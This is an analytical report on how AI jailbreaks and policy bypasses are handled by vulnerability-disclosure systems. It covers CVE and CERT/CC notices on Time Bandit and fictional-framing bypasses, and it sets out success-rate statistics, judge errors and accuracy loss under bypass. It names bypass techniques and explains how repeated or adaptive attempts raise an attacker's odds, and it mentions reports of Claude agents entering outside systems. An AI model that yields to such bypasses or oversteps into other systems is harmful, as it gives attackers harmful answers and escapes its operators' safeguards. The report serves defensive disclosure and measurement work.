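The rules have no separate provision for how a model behaves, so a policy bypass has to pass the same test as any other flaw. The main obstacle is the exclusion for getting past imperfect detection. The CVE Program reworded that exclusion in August 2026 to clarify it, but does not apply rule changes to existing assignments and records. More specific guidance may come from the program's AI working group, which the security company Zafran dates to August 2024. The CVE Board's October 2025 minutes list two topics for the group's draft guide, prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The minutes do not mention policy bypasses, but they record a request for guidance that separates vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, a distinction that is unclear for jailbreak prompts.

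A supplier normally gets the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw in its own product. OpenAI's policy of November 2025 excludes jailbreaks. It also generally reserves no identifiers for problems on OpenAI's own servers, even ordinary security flaws, because it focuses on software that OpenAI distributes. A practical argument for this is that customers usually don't have to do anything when a flaw is fixed on the server. But the CVE Program also recommends an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, even if no one outside the company has to act. OpenAI wrote its policy after both notices came out, so the policy cannot explain why they lack identifiers.

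Since August 2026, the CVE rules have also required every numbering authority, including any supplier that acts as one, to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would restrict the steps needed to assign it and publish the record. An authority that offers no such route loses its right to decide first. This could help finders whose only other channel is a bounty with an NDA, but only if somebody accepts that a bypass is a vulnerability.

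It is also unclear how many identifiers VU#667211 should receive. The rules require a single identifier for products that share the vulnerable code, but products should each have their own if they do not share it or if this is uncertain. The first bypass affected eight services and the second affected seven, so a numbering authority that treated each bypass in each service as a separate vulnerability would assign fifteen identifiers. If it could not tell whether a provider could fix the two bypasses independently, it should combine them, which would leave eight. The number would be lower still if, for example, Copilot and ChatGPT had the same flaw in a shared model.

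CERT/CC's single notice is arguably a better format than separate identifiers for a weakness that many services share, despite its faulty vendor fields. Defenders would learn little more from fifteen identifiers for two techniques than from one notice. NVIDIA similarly objects to identifiers that only restate a class of attack common to all models.

### A chatbot bypass that did get an identifier

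In March 2026, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, assigned the identifier CVE-2026-4399 to a bypass of a much smaller service, 1millionbot's chatbot Millie. INCIBE also coordinated publication. Its advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026), credits David Utón Amaya with the discovery.

The flaw let users get around the chatbot's restrictions and obtain prohibited information or answers outside its intended subject. INCIBE calls it prompt injection, but here too the user is the attacker. INCIBE also says users could run unrelated tasks at the operator's expense, using 1millionbot's resources or an OpenAI API key, presumably the one 1millionbot uses to pay for the underlying model.

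INCIBE does not explain why this bypass qualified, but Millie differs from ChatGPT in several relevant ways. It is an application built on another company's model, and NVIDIA thinks identifiers belong at the application level. It also has version numbers, and misuse imposes a direct cost on the company that runs it. However, INCIBE's record also describes the attacker as evading containment put in place during the model's training, which would apply equally to Time Bandit. The difference in treatment may simply reflect which numbering authority made the decision.

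INCIBE's CVE record has a serious mistake in its product field, which marks 3.6.0 as the affected version and treats all others as unaffected by default. According to INCIBE's advisory, the flaw affects versions before 3.6.0, and 1millionbot fixed it in 3.6.0. The record's solution field matches the advisory. The contradictions in CERT/CC's notices leave a reader unsure, but this mistake would make software that relied on the product field flag the repaired version and miss the vulnerable ones.

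Some other fields are hard to reconcile with the description. INCIBE scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for a serious loss of confidentiality and no other effect, but nothing in the description indicates that anyone's private data was exposed. INCIBE gave a lower score, 7.0, to a second flaw in the same advisory, CVE-2026-4400, which does expose private data by letting anyone who has the identifier of another user's conversation read that conversation. CISA added its own assessment to the bypass record a little over three hours after publication, entering "none" for exploitation and "yes" for whether an attacker could automate the attack.

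The databases also classify this weakness differently. INCIBE's CVE record and advisory use CWE-1427, a category for faulty handling of text that goes into a model's prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026), the entry in its own vulnerability database, uses CWE-77, command injection. NVD's *CVE-2026-4399 Detail*, in the American government's vulnerability database, also uses CWE-77, which it attributes to NIST. The labels are compatible because CWE-1427 is a subcategory of CWE-77, but someone who searched the American database for CWE-1427 could miss one of the few CVE records about a chatbot bypass.

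### CWE-1427, the nearest weakness category

CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and it first appeared in version 4.16 of the catalogue. "Neutralization" in its title means making input harmless before the software acts on it, as a well-built website does with text typed into a search box.

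This description fits Millie fairly well, because an operator gave the chatbot restrictions and a user's text overrode them. It fits Time Bandit less well, because ChatGPT's users are supposed to give the model instructions. The model followed a user's request that its training should have led it to refuse, and it did not need to mistake the user for the developer to do so.

The Common Weakness Enumeration entry cautions that if the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause "might be a different weakness", but it does not name one. The entry also says that training can introduce the weakness it describes if the developer fails to prepare the model for malicious input, which gives some support for using the label more widely. A numbering authority that wants to classify a pure policy bypass therefore has a category that may not apply and no recommended alternative.

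Most of the CVE records that cite CWE-1427 concern software around a model. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 of them in October 2026. One covers a flaw in GitLab that could cause unintended commands to run under another user's name. Another covers a flaw in a set of Amazon tools that let an attacker skip the human approval required before code runs. In cases like these, the harm comes from what the software does with the model's output or on the model's instructions, and users can install fixed versions.

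By early December, the copy of the Common Weakness Enumeration entry that includes the Kiro Web record listed 32 records. One new record, from November, concerns OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product. Logged-in users could get its assistant to reveal its system prompt. VulnCheck gave that leak a CVE identifier and a medium severity score of 5.3. The two prompt leaks in The Librarian received no CVE identifier, so the assignment of identifiers is inconsistent for prompt leaks too.

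Another of the 32 records is unrelated to AI. In a record published on 3 December 2026, IBM cited CWE-1427 for a flaw in its IBM i operating system that can give a user administrator powers because a program loads a code library unsafely. IBM presumably picked the wrong number. Anyone who counts CWE-1427 records to estimate how common chatbot bypasses are will include this flaw and many cases of prompt injection, and will miss every bypass that never received an identifier.

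### MITRE ATLAS and the technique of jailbreaking

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), known as ATLAS, groups attackers' actions under 16 tactics, which are goals such as reconnaissance or stealing data, and describes techniques for reaching them. Each technique has a number, and many carry a maturity label such as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". The July 2026 version catalogues methods, so it has no fields for affected versions, vendor statements or fixes.

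MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* (technique AML.T0054) defines jailbreaking as inducing a language model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviour so that it produces output it should withhold. This definition is wider than a policy bypass of a hosted service because it includes altering the model's parameters directly, which an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot do. The motives MITRE lists include getting harmful content or hidden information and making an AI agent use its tools on the attacker's behalf.

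An advisory could cite AML.T0054 to identify the type of attack, much as curl's advisory cites a CWE number to identify the type of mistake. The machine-readable versions of CERT/CC's two notices do not cite AML.T0054. The label would help someone collect jailbreak reports from many sources, but it would not distinguish Time Bandit from the fictional-framing bypass, or either from thousands of others. MITRE's page on the technique comes from D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, which does not yet link any defences to it.

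### AVID's reports and their test scores

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a public collection of individual bypasses. AVID's *Database* separates reports, which each cover one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence, from vulnerabilities, which are failures that recur. AVID considers the definition of an AI vulnerability unsettled, so for now it is concentrating on reports and has published no new vulnerability entries. This approach is sensible because AVID can record a bypass before the definition is settled.

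AVID sorts its reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, and an "advisory" is based on several incidents judged qualitatively. A "measurement" includes data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that crosses a set threshold or passes a statistical test. CERT/CC's notices have no comparable field, so readers have to work out from the prose how much testing was done.

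AVID's first 58 reports of 2026 restate existing CVE records, mostly for ordinary flaws in AI software. Of the next 66, 63 have "jailbreak" in their titles and the other three concern prompt injection. AVID classes 54 of these 66 as measurements and 12 as issues. The reports after these give results from an automated scanner run against one Chinese model, with a separate report for each test, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of distinct weaknesses.

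AVID-2026-R0061 is typical of the jailbreak measurements. It contains a short description, a table of results from Mozilla's 0DIN programme, a list of the models tested, an impact rating of "Level 3: Significant Risk", a category for the technique and a credit to the finder. The table covers seven models from five companies. For each model, it gives the subject of the forbidden request (an illegal drug), a test score and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The temperature was 0.7 for every model, on a scale up to 2.0.

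The scores run from 55 to 82, with GPT-4o at 73, but the record does not define the unit. A score of 73 could mean that 73% of attempts worked or that a typical answer contained 73% of the content being tested for, and these would have very different consequences for an attacker. The only values that occur are 55, 64, 73 and 82, which are six, seven, eight and nine elevenths rounded to whole percentages. This pattern suggests eleven attempts or a checklist of eleven items for each model.

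Even so, the table gives more detail about the test than either CERT/CC notice. It shows that the bypass worked better against some models than others and that the tester used the same temperature throughout. AVID also labels four of the seven entries as models and three, including GPT-4o, as systems, but does not explain the labels. Nor does it record whether the tests went through a public chat service with all its safeguards running. Users of ChatGPT's ordinary website cannot set the temperature, so the tests probably used an API, where the results might differ.

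The record is less informative about dates and the providers' response. Its reporting date is 19 February 2026, the same date as on most of the other jailbreak reports in that group. AVID probably imported them together, so the date is not good evidence of when 0DIN ran the tests. The record has no fields for when anyone notified the providers, how they replied or any mitigation. CERT/CC's notices have all three, although the entries conflict. A reader who wants both the test results and the providers' response has to find two separate records of the same bypass, which share no identifier.

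## What an advisory shows about exploitability

Exploitability is how feasible it is for an attacker to use a flaw to cause real harm under stated conditions. A reader of CERT/CC's notice on Time Bandit needs separate evidence to conclude that the bypass works dependably, that it still works today and that criminals have used it. The notice supports some of these conclusions better than others. The table lists seven claims that readers may take from an advisory and what CERT/CC's two notices offer for each.

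| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | VU#733789 (Time Bandit) | VU#667211 (several providers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass worked once | A complete, dated transcript and the rule that the answer broke | CERT/CC's description of its own test | A general description; DeepSeek accepts that its example was a jailbreak |
| Others reproduced it | A second tester's result, on a separate account | Yes, by CERT/CC | None stated |
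| It works reliably | Successes out of a stated number of attempts, with a rule for judging them | "Several times in a row" | None |
| It works on the version now running | A recent test of a named version | None | None |
| The output is correct and useful | An expert's check, or accuracy on questions with known answers | None | None |
| Someone has used it to do harm | Records of the misuse, linked to an incident outside the service | None | None |
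| It has been fixed | Tests before and after the change, with old and new prompts | CERT/CC's statement | CERT/CC's statement about unnamed vendors |

Advisories for ordinary software often leave some of these cells empty too, but readers can run the missing tests themselves. Readers of a notice about a hosted service depend on what the testers recorded at the time.

### One success and one reproduction

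A screenshot of a forbidden answer is weak evidence that a bypass worked even once. It is easy to edit, and it leaves out earlier messages, stored memories and personal settings that may have shaped the answer. A full transcript removes most of these doubts. The finder should also make the same request without the technique in a new conversation, because if the service still answers, the technique hasn't bypassed anything.

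Neither notice includes this comparison. In the Time Bandit case, ChatGPT warned that the prompt broke its usage policies. This warning is a partial substitute because it shows that one safeguard had classed the prompt as forbidden.

When someone else reproduces a bypass, it is much less likely that the finder invented the result, misread it or had an unusual account. CERT/CC reproduced Time Bandit. In VU#667211, it reports that the two bypasses worked on each of the listed services but does not say who ran the tests. CERT/CC normally tries to verify a report before accepting a case, so it may have run some of them itself. DeepSeek's statement is better evidence for its own service. The company had a strong incentive to deny the bypass, and it disputed the supposed leak, yet it accepted that the example was a jailbreak. The notice contains no comparable admission from any other provider.

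Reproducing a bypass shows little about how often it works. A tester who keeps trying will eventually reproduce a bypass that fails 99 times in 100, and may describe it in the same words as one that worked on the first try.

### How often it works

A bypass with success rate p works at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a rate of 1% gives an attacker about a 63% chance in a hundred attempts. At p = 0.1%, the attacker needs about a thousand attempts for the same chance. A patient attacker with a script can therefore use a bypass that most testers would call broken.

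The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failures. A bypass that works 10% of the time will still fail every time in about 4% of 30-attempt tests. Thirty straight failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 9.5%. The upper limit after n straight failures is about 3/n, so a tester needs roughly 300 attempts, all failures, to show that the rate is below 1%.

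Successes can be read in a similar way. CERT/CC writes that it replicated the Time Bandit behaviour "several times in a row". If "several" meant three out of three, the true rate could have been as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Five out of five would raise that lower limit to 55%. Both figures hold only if CERT/CC counted every attempt, starting with the first. Even a 37% success rate would give an attacker a 90% chance of at least one success in five tries, so there is fairly good evidence that Time Bandit was practical to use in the winter of 2024–25. CERT/CC adds that some versions of the technique worked better than others, but gives no counts.

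A large test that finds no bypass can still mislead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recruited 183 people to attack an early version of its classifiers. They spent about 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 answer ten prohibited questions for a $15,000 prize, and nobody got past all the safeguards. A public test that followed produced a full bypass within days. The first test showed only what its participants could do with the methods they thought of, and the public test included different people.

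### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, but neither assumption is reliable for a chat service.

Success rates differ greatly between requests. Suppose a bypass has an average success rate of 1% across a hundred forbidden questions. If every question has a 1% chance on each attempt, a hundred attempts at any one of them have a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the bypass always works on one question and never on the others, a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen question still have only a 1% chance. Real services probably fall between these extremes. Whenever the rate varies between questions, calculating from the average overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed on a randomly chosen question.

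Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a test of commercial models, found that failures on single messages were "concentrated, not distributed", with a few techniques and a few kinds of content accounting for most of the risk. The leading kinds of content were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. An overall attack success rate can therefore reflect mostly profanity, in which case a reader worried about weapons would learn little from it.

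Attackers also learn from refusals, so the formula understates the chances of someone who improves with practice. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco's success rates across 15 models ranged from 2% to 65% with a single message, and from 8% to 88% when the attacker could adapt over several turns. But repeated attempts can attract the provider's attention. If account monitoring leads to a ban after twenty suspicious messages, the attacker must open a new account to make the other eighty attempts.

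An advisory could cover most of this in two or three sentences. It would report the number of attempts and successes for each subject, whether the tester changed the wording between attempts, and whether each attempt began in a new conversation.

### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

A success rate also depends on how success is judged. Researchers who make thousands of attempts can't read every answer, so they use a judge, usually another language model, to mark each answer as harmful or not. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated bypass attempts, shows how much the choice of judge can affect the success rate.

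The study ran two judges, called Granite and HarmBench, over four million answers from a small open model. Granite marked 4.4% of them as successful bypasses, and HarmBench marked 0.3%. The researchers then labelled a sample of 500 answers by hand. Only 14% of the answers Granite had marked as successful were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. But HarmBench missed more of the harmful answers. Of those that at least one judge had flagged, HarmBench caught only 30%, while Granite caught 85%.

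False alarms are especially misleading when someone makes many attempts. On the 20 prompts the model resisted most strongly, Granite alone flagged 97 answers, and people judged only 2 of them harmful. A judge that wrongly marks one refusal in a hundred as a success will report at least one success in 63% of runs of 100 attempts, even if the bypass never works. A graph of such results would make it look as if every safeguard eventually fails.

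Harmful answers that the judges missed may matter more. People found 3 harmful answers among 96 that both judges had passed as harmless. The judges passed 3.8 million answers in total, so the same rate would mean roughly 119,000 missed harmful answers, about four times the estimated number among those flagged. This estimate is rough because it rests on three answers, but it shows that the true success rate in this experiment is still very uncertain after four million attempts and a careful hand check.

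### Whether it works on the version now running

Only a recent test can show that a bypass works today, and the tester has to record which model answered and through which product. VU#733789 and VU#667211 are now evidence only of past behavior. VU#733789 names a model, ChatGPT-4o, but does not give the date of CERT/CC's test. VU#667211 names only services, such as Claude and Gemini, each of which has run on several models since.

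Old bypasses tend to stop working as providers release new models. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for buying bypasses, tried its catalogue of known techniques on three successive Claude models. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that its catalogue still matters, but a steep fall in the numbers is not the result that would best serve that interest.

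By these counts, most 18-month-old bypasses no longer work. But 91 techniques still worked after at least one attempt to make the model more robust, so a new release is not enough reason to assume that a particular bypass has stopped working.

### Whether the answers are correct and useful

A model that answers a forbidden question can still answer it badly. CERT/CC's notices address accuracy only once, in DeepSeek's statement that the internal parameters its model seemed to reveal were hallucinations. Otherwise, the notices list subjects on which the services gave forbidden answers but don't show whether anyone could have used those answers.

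Checking the quality of bypassed answers is difficult because few people can tell good instructions for a weapon from bad ones, and those who can have good reason not to publish their assessments. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, was an early attempt that used a language model to score how specific and convincing the answers were. In its tests, many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were of poor quality. Providers have long since replaced the models tested, and an answer can score as convincing but still be wrong.

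Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the need for a weapons expert by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, using school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology. In some experiments, a standing instruction or extra training made the model refuse the whole subject. In others, a second model reworded the mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing refusals. The researchers also made versions about unicorns and magic potions to check that the strange wording alone did not confuse the model.

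They then applied eight kinds of bypass and compared the answers with those of the unrestricted model. If B is the unrestricted model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the answers obtained through the bypass, the "jailbreak tax" is

(B − J) / B

which is the share of the original accuracy that the attacker loses. Refusals do not count towards J, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from the chance of getting one.

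The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92% of a model's normal accuracy, depending on the bypass. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally solved about 94% of the school problems. One bypass cut that to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. Some bypasses got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer in more than 99% of cases but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. The wrong answers could look authoritative. In one problem about the difference between two smugglers' pay, the bypassed model gave a detailed explanation and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

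Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a bypass worked and how much it reduced accuracy, so ranking bypasses by success rate alone can put them in the wrong order. If a model is right 94% of the time, a bypass that gets an answer on 99% of attempts but loses 90% of that accuracy yields a correct answer about 9% of the time. A bypass that gets an answer on 20% of attempts and loses no accuracy yields a correct answer 19% of the time, making it twice as useful to an attacker.

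### Stronger models lose less

The 2025 results suggested that many bypasses make a model's answers worse, which offered some reassurance. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Anthropic, removes much of that reassurance. It tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models. Most came from bounty submissions and expert testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, whereas earlier work had mainly used academic attacks. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, tried ten ways of phrasing each request, and kept the best result for each bypass, as a determined attacker would.

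Under a bypass, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and it still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a bypass. Zhu and colleagues recommend that nobody rely on lost accuracy when arguing that a model is safe. Anthropic has an interest in how its models appear, but these results weaken an argument that providers might like to use.

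Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement when they compared Llama models of three sizes. The results may differ because the studies used different bypasses. In Anthropic's set, 19 of the 28 hid the request in some kind of code, and much of the weaker models' loss of accuracy came from failing to decode it. Stronger models decode it correctly and have little trouble afterwards. Bypasses that relied on role-play or planted instructions reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model above Haiku 4.5. Time Bandit and the two techniques in VU#667211 also work through ordinary conversation, so they would probably reduce recent models' accuracy only slightly, although nobody has measured this.

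The bypasses still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 on a longer, agentic biology task, a subset of the bypasses reduced performance by 40% on average. The drop in performance is therefore smaller for an attacker who needs one fact than for one who needs a whole project done.

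Most of the 28 bypasses did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the accuracy they preserved was of no use against the real service. One automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, however, got 92% to 100% of exchanges past the classifier on three models and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. These rates come from 25 harmful biology prompts, and even if all 25 got past, the classifier could still catch up to 11% of such exchanges. The researchers measured evasion on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless ones, and assumed that the accuracy would carry over to the harmful ones. The exchanges that passed the classifier could also include some in which the model itself declined to help.

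Whether an attacker can recognise a correct answer matters as much as the average accuracy. An attacker can judge a phishing email by reading it and test malicious code by running it. But a person with no training in biology who makes a hundred attempts may end up with several conflicting protocols and no way to choose among them. The repeated-attempt formula gives the chance that at least one answer is good, but a good answer is much less useful to an attacker who can't identify it.

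*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an accurate test of whether answers obtained through a bypass would work in practice could also help attackers refine their methods. An advisory can avoid most of that risk by reporting that a qualified person checked the answers and giving that person's overall conclusion, while leaving out the marked answers.

### Whether anyone has used it to do harm

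CERT/CC's impact fields describe what an attacker could do. To show that someone has done it, an investigator has to establish that a person used the bypass, got an answer and then used that answer to harm somebody. The evidence for these steps is in different places. A phishing email doesn't contain the prompt that produced it, so the victim and the police usually can't tell whether a chat service wrote it, let alone whether the sender had to get past a safeguard. The provider has the conversation but does not see what the user did next.

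The use of a particular bypass is therefore usually visible only in the provider's logs, and even those are incomplete evidence. A bypass that gets past the classifiers may also escape the monitoring that would lead a person to read the conversation, so the most effective techniques may be the least likely to be found. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also use outside partners and public sources to find misuse, which should catch some of what automated detection misses.

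Providers publish part of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users in five biological cases got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research to evade the safeguards. This is good evidence that people try to get past safeguards in real use, including on dangerous subjects. Anthropic describes work that could support a weapon, but this does not show that anybody made one.

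The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable and Mythos, the most capable families, appeared in only one case, which involved illicit distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Stronger safeguards on Fable could explain this, but so could timing, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June. The public case studies do not show which explanation is right.

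Misuse does not always involve a bypass. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, summarises an Anthropic review of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Of these, 560 (about two thirds) had used AI to write malware. The figure does not show how many had to bypass a safeguard, because a user can split a harmful project into requests that look innocent and get an ordinary answer to each. To connect such reports with advisories, a provider would have to say which technique the user relied on. If the technique has a CERT/CC number, citing it in the case study would be enough.

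Criminal markets offer some evidence beyond the logs. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reports that a community of cybercriminals had begun to test and distribute a method of bypassing Claude's restrictions, and that a hacker had turned it into a paid service for attacks. A market shows that some people expect a bypass to be worth money. It is weaker evidence that the bypass works, because sellers in criminal forums have an incentive to exaggerate.

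The bypasses that attackers value most may never appear in an advisory. Some people who discover a new bypass keep it secret so that they can use it before providers close it, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). Others, such as Kuszmar, disclose theirs. Published bypasses are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and a lack of known harm from them is little evidence that the private ones are harmless.

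### Why the official list of exploited flaws misses bypasses

Security teams often check CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue to learn whether attackers are using an ordinary software flaw. The catalogue lists flaws by CVE identifier. In one week in June 2026, CISA added four, for flaws in products from Splunk, Cisco, LiteSpeed and Joomla, according to *Policy Pulse*. Neither of CERT/CC's bypass notices has a CVE identifier, so CISA could not record exploitation of those bypasses in the catalogue, even with strong evidence.

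A bypass without an identifier never enters the risk calculation that CISA introduced for American federal agencies on 10 June 2026, in a directive that replaced its fixed repair deadlines. *Policy Pulse* lists four inputs to the calculation: how exposed the affected system is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much technical damage it does. An agency would have no patch to install for such a bypass, but it might want to stop its staff from using the service or ask the provider for an explanation.

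A bypass that has an identifier, like the one in the Millie chatbot, could in principle appear in the catalogue, but only if someone had evidence of exploitation. For a hosted service, the provider holds most of that evidence. Attacks on ordinary software often leave traces on victims' machines that outside investigators can examine, but a policy bypass leaves none there. Absence from the catalogue is therefore reasonable evidence that attackers have not been seen using a well-known flaw in, say, a network router, but almost no evidence about a jailbreak.

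### Whether it has been fixed

CERT/CC records Time Bandit as mitigated, and writes in the other notice that various vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". Neither notice describes a test after the change. Evidence of a fix would include the success rate before the change and the rates afterwards for the original wording and for new variants. The earlier rate is needed because a fall from 2% to 0% means much less than a fall from 90% to 0%.

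The repeated-attempt arithmetic also applies to mitigations. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, each attempt still has a 1% chance of success, and an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Whether this matters depends on how soon the provider notices the blocked attempts and closes the account.

A dispute over one of the bypasses in VU#667211 shows what happens when nobody publishes such figures. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), a July 2026 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, described several techniques that Kuszmar said worked on nearly all the major models. One was the fictional-framing bypass, which he had reported to CERT/CC and named Inception. He called for slower deployment, more openness from providers and large-scale safety research.

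iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site dated 5 December, recounts what Kuszmar says happened next. He had found seven techniques, two of which worked on Claude. He reported these to Anthropic, which called them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried Inception again and found that Claude still yielded to exactly the same prompts. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports. The article appeared under the byline "newsbot" and relays Kuszmar's side of the story, so it is second-hand evidence from an interested party. Kuszmar does have a record of accurate reporting, since CERT/CC reproduced his Time Bandit bypass independently.

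If the account is right, it contradicts "resolved" in the strong sense that the original prompts no longer work. It would not contradict the weaker claim that they work less often, unless Kuszmar succeeded on most of his attempts. Both sides could also be telling the truth. Anthropic may have blocked the technique on its 2025 models and lost that protection when it trained their successors. It may have protected some models or products but not the one Kuszmar used. Or "resolved" may have meant only that staff had closed the report. Losing the protection in newer models would be a regression, which software makers try to catch by rerunning old tests on every new release. Anthropic could do the same with reported bypasses.

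iGuRu.gr also reports Kuszmar's complaint that even the most basic blocklist should have stopped prompts that Anthropic had already seen. As a criticism of the company's process, this is fair if the facts are as he describes them. As a standard for a fix, it is too low. A list of forbidden wordings would defeat his retest while leaving the technique intact for anyone who changed a few words. Kuszmar further links the unanswered reports to incidents in which Claude agents got into outside systems. A user talking a chat service out of its rules and an agent entering a system it should not are different failures, and the retest is not evidence about the second.

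A fair retest would give both sides something to check. It would record:

- the date, the exact model identifier, the product or API, the type of account, and any notice that the service had rerouted the request;
- the original prompts, which the finder and the provider can exchange privately, and a set of new variants that the provider has not seen;
- the result of asking the same questions plainly, without the bypass;
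- every attempt, including the failures, with each one started in a new conversation;
- the rule for counting a success, written down before the test, and preferably applied by someone who does not know which prompts are which.

The number of attempts needed depends on the claim being tested. One documented success is enough to refute the claim that the original wording never works. A tester needs about 300 failures in a row to support the claim that it now works less than 1% of the time. Providers can make that many attempts far more easily than an outsider, whose account may be banned partway through. CERT/CC could organise the test as a neutral party, since it already has Kuszmar's report and a channel to Anthropic.

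## How the severity of a bypass is rated

Once a test shows that a bypass works, the provider has to decide how urgently to respond. It can't treat every bypass as an emergency, because new ones will keep appearing. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The software industry's standard severity score, CVSS, gives odd results for policy bypasses, and several organisations have built their own scales.

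### CVSS and policy bypasses

CVSS version 3.1 calculates a base score from two parts, how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does. Consider a bypass that anyone can use over the internet, without an account, special conditions or a victim's cooperation. It gets the highest value on all four questions about ease:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The damage part covers the confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) of the affected system:

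impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Each letter is 0 if there is no loss, 0.22 if the loss is low and 0.56 if it is high. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the impact is zero, the base score is also zero, no matter how easy the flaw is to exploit.

The CVSS score of a typical bypass depends on how the rater interprets integrity. Such a bypass exposes no data, alters no records and leaves the service running, so a rater who reads the definitions literally will give it 0.0. Another rater might argue that the provider's rules are part of how the service should behave, and that an answer which breaks them is a low loss of integrity. The impact subscore is then 1.41 and the overall score is 5.3, or "Medium" (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N in CVSS shorthand). A rater who considered the loss high would arrive at 7.5,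 or "High".

None of these scores reflects harm to third parties. A bypass that produces a rude poem and one that produces working ransomware both score 5.3 if the rater counts each broken rule as a low loss of integrity. Details that hardly matter can also change the score. Only one of the two routes into Time Bandit required an account. If the rater counts an ordinary account as a privilege, that route scores 4.3 and the other 5.3, although an attacker gets the same kind of answer from both.

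CVSS 4.0 separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to "subsequent" systems, meaning others that the flaw also affects. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* sets out three levels for subsequent systems. The level is low if no loss is rated high, medium if at least one is, and high if the damage threatens human safety. Only an organisation adjusting the score to its own circumstances can enter the safety value, so the base score that a provider or coordinator publishes does not include it.

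It is also doubtful whether the victims of a bypass count as subsequent systems, because someone who gets malicious code from a chat service still has to carry out a separate attack with it. Version 4.0 therefore does not settle the original disagreement, and it widens the gap between the two possible scores. The bypass described above scores 0.0 with no loss and 6.9 with a low loss of integrity.

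Even some people who work only on ordinary software criticise CVSS. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that organisations that choose what to fix by CVSS severity alone do no better than those that choose at random. The score does not account for whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system.

### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a severity scale for AI flaws, which the company's security team uses to sort reports. For an attack on a model's answers, the rating depends on what happens to other users. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. It is Important if the victim has to click on something. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls the problem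 a "content-related issue" and assesses it under its responsible AI principles, with no severity rating.

A policy bypass that affects only the attacker's own session falls into this unrated group. This can look perverse, because Microsoft gives a Low rating to a flaw that lets an attacker extract another user's prompt, even if the prompt contains nothing confidential, but no rating to a bypass that yields instructions for a weapon. A missing rating, like a bounty exclusion, doesn't mean the instructions are harmless, but it leaves finders and customers with no published severity level to compare with those of other flaws.

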